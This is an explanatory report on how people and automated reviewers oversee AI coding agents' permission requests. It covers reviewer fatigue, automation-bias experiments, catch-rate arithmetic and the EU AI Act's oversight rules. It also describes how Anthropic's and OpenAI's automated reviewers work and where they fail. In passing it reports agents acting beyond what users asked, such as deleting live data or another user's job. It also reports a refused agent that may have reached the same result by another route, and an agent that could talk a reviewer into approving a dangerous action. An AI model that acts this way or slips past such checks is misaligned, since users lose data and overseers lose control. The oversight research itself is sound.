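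Careful review takes up the reviewer's time immediately, but the reviewer seldom sees it prevent harm. If one request in 200 is dangerous, there is a 78 percent chance that 50 requests in a row contain no danger. Reading those 50 closely would have the same result as approving them unread, but would take longer. When a reviewer does catch a mistake, the benefit may also go to the company or its customers, while the reviewer is the one who has to meet the deadline.

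*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500. In the second system, each routine request uses attention the person will need for the dangerous one, even though the system looks safer because the person sees more actions. The results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from measurements of people, so they don't show how many requests a real reviewer can handle before starting to fail.

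Sometimes reading a request more closely wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information for them to judge it. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. If people learn from requests like this that reading is pointless, they may stop reading the informative ones too.

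#### Loss of skill

Some decline may last longer than a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They draw on an older idea, the "irony of automation", that the operator of a very capable system gets little practice and is least prepared when it fails. If the agent does every migration, the manager may forget how the billing software uses the customer table, and a break between sessions won't restore that knowledge.

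This position paper collects evidence from several fields but doesn't measure how fast reviewers of agents lose their skill. A company could measure this by giving the same reviewers the same kinds of planted requests a year apart.

### What developers say about their own attention

The study that included the developer who stopped caring combined 18 interviews, held between June and August 2026, with a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of those practitioners, 107 received the questions about permission requests and could choose more than one answer.

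| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About a third (33.6 percent) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described a day when nobody was going to read anything because a delivery was due in three hours.

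In the survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Clearly dangerous commands in the middle of a coding session should often meet both conditions, yet Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 percent of them. The survey and the test involved different people in different situations, but the gap is still a good reason to test reviewers rather than rely on their descriptions of their own habits.

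The survey's respondents came from professional contacts, social media and online communities, so they may overrepresent people with strong feelings about permissions. Respondents may also not notice their own carelessness or may prefer not to admit it.

The interviews also show a problem with counting catches. One participant refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The participant couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. A company that records every rejection as a catch should check that the agent didn't reach the same result by another route.

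The researchers also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. The manager may have clicked "approve" on a busy Friday mainly because she was in a hurry, and a system that learns from those clicks could misjudge what she wants.

### The cost of each catch

The catch rate also determines how much reviewing time it takes to stop one dangerous action. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and spends five seconds on each. The reviewing takes 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, she stops on average

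5 × 0.136 = 0.68 dangerous requests

and 4.32 get through. Each catch therefore costs 83 / 0.68 minutes, or about two hours. At $30 an hour, that is $61. At the late-session rate of 5 percent, a catch takes more than five and a half hours.

These figures leave out false rejections, interruptions and the agent's waiting time, so they understate the burden of review. Two hours is still well worth spending to stop the agent from destroying the customer records, but not to stop it from putting a file in the wrong folder.

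Aiming only to minimize review time per catch can let more dangerous requests through. If the reviewer spent 30 seconds on each request and stopped 60 percent of the dangerous ones, each catch would take about two hours and 47 minutes. Her work would look less efficient, but only two dangerous requests would get through instead of more than four. The slower review would add 417 minutes and 2.32 catches, or about three hours for each additional catch. That time would be worth spending if a dangerous action costs more than about $90. No experiment here shows that 30 seconds would produce a catch rate of 60 percent, so a company would have to test both speeds with planted requests.

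### Earlier experiments on automation bias

Psychologists measured how people follow faulty automation long before coding agents existed. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and responded when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong, while the gauges and map were always right.

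The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. A manager would make one if she overlooked the missing phone numbers because the agent's report didn't mention them.

On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed the wrong advice on 3.92 of the six, on average. These commission errors are closer to the errors made at an approval gate, where the manager might approve a deletion even though the record counts in front of her don't match.

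The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right about 94 percent of the time, so a belief that it was nearly perfect doesn't explain these errors. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more errors. Students still responded correctly to more events with the aid (89 out of 100) than without it (84), because it handled most events properly. A company that looked only at these totals would have missed the new kinds of error.

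A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's advice, and another that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every piece of advice.

The instruction to verify, the displayed reminder and the second person made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong advice or missed events when the aid was silent. Explaining these errors reduced the number of times people followed wrong advice from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

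The participants were students using simple instruments, and the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. A trained colleague who checks the migration independently may be more useful, but the results are a reason to test a warning label before relying on it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

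The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop.

An approval gate helps with the last two, but the others depend on what the reviewer knows and sees. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the gate would be hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement for effective oversight, though the article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require planted requests. Skitka's second experiment suggests that teaching reviewers about automation bias is worthwhile but isn't enough, since people who had learned about it still followed the faulty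 aid 2.59 times out of six on average.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification made by certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Separate verification is important here, since Skitka's pairs shared one display and did no better than people working alone.

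These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists their start dates as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses in the law's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The first date was originally August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed it, according to the National Law Review. Annex III includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that moves a small company's customer records.

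## Raising the catch rate: fewer requests, better requests and automated reviewers

If planted requests show that the manager stops only one dangerous action in seven, telling her to pay more attention probably won't help much. The company can do more by changing which requests she sees and what she has to do in the approval box. It can also give routine requests to an automated reviewer.

### Asking less often

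*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper that treats attention as limited, uses a simulation rather than human subjects to estimate how many requests a tiring reviewer should see. Its author, Emre Turan, took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labeled each one safe, needing approval or forbidden. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions at or above a chosen score go to the reviewer, and the rest run without review.

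The simulated reviewer's reliability, meaning her chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests she has already seen:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far and *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. By the 45th she stops 60 percent of the dangerous ones, and from the 65th onward she stops only 20 percent.

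The guard lets dangerous actions run unreviewed if it sends the human reviewer too few requests, but too many requests tire her before the dangerous ones arrive. The simulation finds the share of actions to send her that lets the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to show her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
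|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. Nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers, who also make mistakes when fresh.

Even under the best policy in the table, the reviewer sees about two-thirds of the actions. That is partly because Turan chose difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 were forbidden or needed approval. In ordinary work, nearly all requests are harmless, so a reasonable guard could probably send the reviewer a much smaller share.

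People may also disagree about which actions to hold back. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three different reviewers. It called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. A company that sets a cutoff is therefore choosing whose tolerance for risk to apply, and it should probably choose that of whoever would bear the loss.

Another way to ask less often is to combine requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. The manager could review steps two to four of the migration as one batch, with the record counts beside them, because she can still undo all three. The deletion should be reviewed separately.

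### The 1,000 requests again

Suppose fixed rules select 20 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, and these 20 include four of the five dangerous ones. The manager gives each a minute and catches 60 percent of the dangerous requests she sees. She then stops

4 × 0.6 = 2.4 dangerous requests

in 20 minutes, compared with 0.68 in 83 minutes when she skimmed everything. Each catch takes a little over eight minutes and costs about $4.

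These figures are assumptions. The 60 percent is close to what people achieved in the simulated day of 18 actions, where bad actions were also fairly common, but no experiment has tested this arrangement.

The fifth dangerous request never reaches her. Imagine that it is "python3 cleanup.py", which the rules treat as housekeeping, and that the script deletes last year's invoices. However carefully she reads the other 20 requests, this one goes through. Her overall catch rate is therefore

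share of dangerous requests selected × catch rate among those = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent

Showing her fewer requests doesn't help if she reads them no better. At her old catch rate of 13.6 percent, she would stop only 0.54 of the four dangerous requests, fewer than before. To stop more than before, she would have to catch more than 17 percent of the dangerous requests she sees (0.136 / 0.8).

The company should therefore test the rules and the manager separately. It can plant some dangerous requests before the sorting to measure how many the rules pass on to her, and others among the 20 to measure how many she stops.

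### Making the reviewer think first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that makes people reason about a decision before they can continue. An approval box could have the manager enter her own judgment before she sees the agent's estimate, make her wait, or require her to give a reason.

In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analyzed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

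| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. For the full choice of ingredient and replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance.

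Overall accuracy was no better with the forcing designs than with the suggestion shown at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice, which would mean more false rejections at an approval gate. Participants also found them more complex.

None of the three designs did reliably better than the others, so a company could start with whichever interrupts its reviewers least. For the migration, the approval box might hide the agent's "90 percent" until the manager has written down how many customers the new database should contain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the reviewer's view first, partly so that somebody can audit it. They also suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

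### Intervening when trust is high

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI should change its behavior when people trust it too much. Laypeople (30 per condition) answered science questions, and doctors (20 per condition) diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then switch. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

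Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but 8 percent when it was lower. They had all recorded their own diagnosis beforehand, so doing this did not fully protect them from accepting the AI's errors.

In one version, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8 to 20 percent. Giving such reasons on every problem helped less. When the AI was overconfident, high-trust participants who always saw the reasons did worse than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people look less closely at the reasons when they always appear.

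A forced ten-second pause after the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. To get distrustful participants to accept good advice more often, the researchers showed an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the answer, but it made little difference.

The researchers then used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each of two conditions. The model gave reasons against its answer when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent, and the share of correct answers that people rejected at low trust fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent. These percentages cover only problems where the participant and the model first disagreed.

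The method is hard to copy in an office because the manager doesn't rate her trust after every approval or learn immediately whether she was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of answers and outcomes, but none of their methods reliably identified when trust was high.

The company could watch for cruder signs of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or whether the reviewer misses planted errors. If the reviewer misses one, the company could give them a break or switch to another reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. Some reviewers who know that the software measures review time will just leave the approval box open for longer.

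### Later tests of thought-demanding prompts

The study closest to plan approval had less encouraging results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the resulting draft. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

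The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, significantly fewer than the group that imagined a failure. But it did not differ significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed", so the study doesn't show that prompting people to look for assumptions is better than no prompt.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result. The odds of an accurate judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The two analyses also have conflicting results on whether people judged flawed or sound plans more accurately, so one of them may contain an error. Participants found the prompt about a failed step more helpful, although the group that used it over-relied the most.

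In other tests, forcing designs did not help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. *Who Does What* (2026) cites research in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

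These prompts are therefore worth trying on a few important requests, but a company shouldn't count on them. A ten-second pause before each of the 1,000 requests would take two hours and 47 minutes, while pausing before only the 20 selected ones would take three minutes and 20 seconds. If a question appears every time, reviewers may also start answering it without thinking, and a manager in a hurry can always type "looks fine". Nobody appears to have tested whether typing a reason makes reviewers stop more dangerous commands.

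### Letting reviewers edit the request

A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has to stop work she wants done whenever she has a doubt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering alternatives instead of a single recommendation. For step six, the approval box could offer three choices:

- delete the old database now;
- save a backup first, then delete it;
- switch it off for a week and ask again.

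The last two let the manager act on a vague doubt without justifying a refusal. In the earlier cost formula, they reduce the harm done by a needless rejection, so she can be more careful.

There is little evidence for this. In He and colleagues' experiment, editing rarely repaired the flawed currency plan and made some sound plans worse. The study did not measure whether people stopped dangerous actions.

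A short list of choices should cause fewer clumsy edits than a blank text field. But if the agent writes the list, it may leave out the choice that matters, such as asking the accountant about her spreadsheets, so the manager also needs a way to write her own instruction. The software should check the edited request by the same rules as the original, because people can type the wrong database name too.

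### Reviewers who gain from approval

A reviewer may also approve too readily because a refusal would hurt her more than it would hurt the company. If the manager has promised to finish the migration by Friday, a delay would embarrass her, but lost records would mostly harm the accountant and the customers.

Under the earlier formula for the best cutoff, the company's best policy stopped 93 percent of bad requests when 5 percent of requests were bad and a bad action cost $1,000. If the manager bears the whole cost of a delay but only a tenth of the loss from a bad action, the best policy for her stops 63 percent, even though she is just as good at recognizing bad requests.

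Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who reviews an AI's work should not benefit from its approval. They also recommend rewarding good oversight and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They did not test how much these changes would raise the catch rate.

In a small company, the accountant could approve the deletion instead of the manager, because missing records would hurt her more and she has less reason to want the job finished on Friday. This takes some of her time, and the agent has to wait until she is free. She may also know less about the database, so she needs the record counts and the results of the one-week test. If both of them review the request, they should look at the evidence separately, unlike the pairs in Skitka's experiment.

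### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer reads every request it receives without getting bored. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the catch rate of Anthropic's auto mode stayed level however long the session lasted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that only read information run without review, as do those that the user's narrow rules permit. The same applies to edits inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes later.
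2. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a language model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking.
3. If the first answer is to block, the model examines the same information again and reasons through the case before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If nobody can answer because the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

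Auto mode also suspends the broad standing permissions described earlier, such as a rule that allows any Python program.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer that a dangerous action was safe. The manager, by contrast, approves the deletion because the agent reported that the copying went well.

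The reviewing model treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the job might belong to somebody else.

### Its published errors

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The table shows how often it made mistakes with the quick check alone and with both stages.

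| Mistake | Actions tested | Quick check | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to send sensitive data outside | 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false rejections but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

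If these rates applied to the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, the automated reviewer would stop about 4.2 of the five dangerous ones, while the manager spent 20 minutes and stopped 2.4. The reviewer would also wrongly block about four harmless requests, but after a wrong block the agent usually only has to try again. Anthropic's test cases came from software engineers' work, however, and a company that moves customer records may face dangers that are easier or harder to recognize.

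In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic says that auto mode, with its 17 percent miss rate, is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backward for people who approve every action carefully. The second group may be small, since the testers' results suggest that few people review carefully during long sessions.

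### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode earlier in 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In an October 22 update, Anthropic said it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached them.

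Many people will therefore have an automated reviewer without having chosen one, and some will use it for work quite unlike the coding sessions in Anthropic's published tests.

### Did it reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model rated how harmful each session's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The auto mode rate was lower at every level of harm that Anthropic tested.

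The result is encouraging, but it could come from how Anthropic selected the sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3 percent in manual mode (63 / 1,000) and 2.4 percent in auto mode (63 / 2,625). Auto mode would then look much safer even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or what share of sessions in each mode received one.

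Users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more harm. They may also have had broad standing permissions that auto mode would have suspended, so some of the harm may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The model that rated the sessions may also have rated some of them wrongly.

A fairer test would randomly assign similar users to each mode and count harmful actions in all their sessions, flagged or not. Until someone runs one, the comparison is weaker evidence for automated review than the experiment with planted commands, where the testers and the reviewer judged the same requests.

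### OpenAI's version

OpenAI offers a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, for Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When an action would exceed those limits, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI says this agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. The company keeps the two roles separate because it optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want to separate human reviewers from those who gain from approval.

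OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In the company's internal use, Auto-review approved about 99 percent of requests. As with human reviewers, that rate doesn't show how many of the approved requests were dangerous. Codex sends requests to the user by default, so Auto-review reviews them only if somebody changes that setting (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*).

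According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer judges only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. A harmful action inside the boundary runs without review, as the cleanup script did in the earlier example. If the sandbox gives Codex full access to the old customer database, the command that deletes it may never reach Auto-review. To have such commands reviewed, the company would have to place the live database outside the boundary.

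OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses Codex internally. OpenAI lets low-risk everyday actions run freely inside the boundary and requires review for higher-risk ones.

### What an automated reviewer can't know

An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it may miss the same errors as the agent. Vaughan (2026) points out that Codex's reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the agent it reviews. He cites code-review data suggesting that an AI product comments less on code from the same product than on code from a rival. This is weak evidence, because fewer comments may mean better code and the data don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

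A reviewer model could still plausibly make the same mistake as the agent. If the agent takes "clear out the inactive customers" as an order to delete them, a similar model may read it the same way. A reviewer from another company might help, but the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected were too high even when one company's model judged another's work. A company should test any pair of agent and reviewer on the mistakes the agent actually makes.

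The reviewer also cannot check for wishes that nobody has written down. The manager may know that some inactive customers have a five-year warranty and that the company must keep their records. If she has not mentioned this to the agent, neither the agent nor the reviewer has any reason to protect those records.

The design of Anthropic's reviewer creates another problem for step six. Suppose the manager wrote, "Delete the old database once the comparison passes." The reviewer receives her message, the comparison command and the deletion command, but not the result of the comparison. It therefore can't determine whether she would still want the deletion, so somebody has to check the record counts.

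Automated review is therefore better suited to the hundreds of commands in the first four steps than to the deletion in step six. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Administrators at the manager's company can enforce this by adding the deletion of live databases to the actions that auto mode's reviewer must never approve, instead of relying on the reviewer to recognize the danger. The agent then can't delete a live database in auto mode, so the manager has to switch modes or run the command herself.
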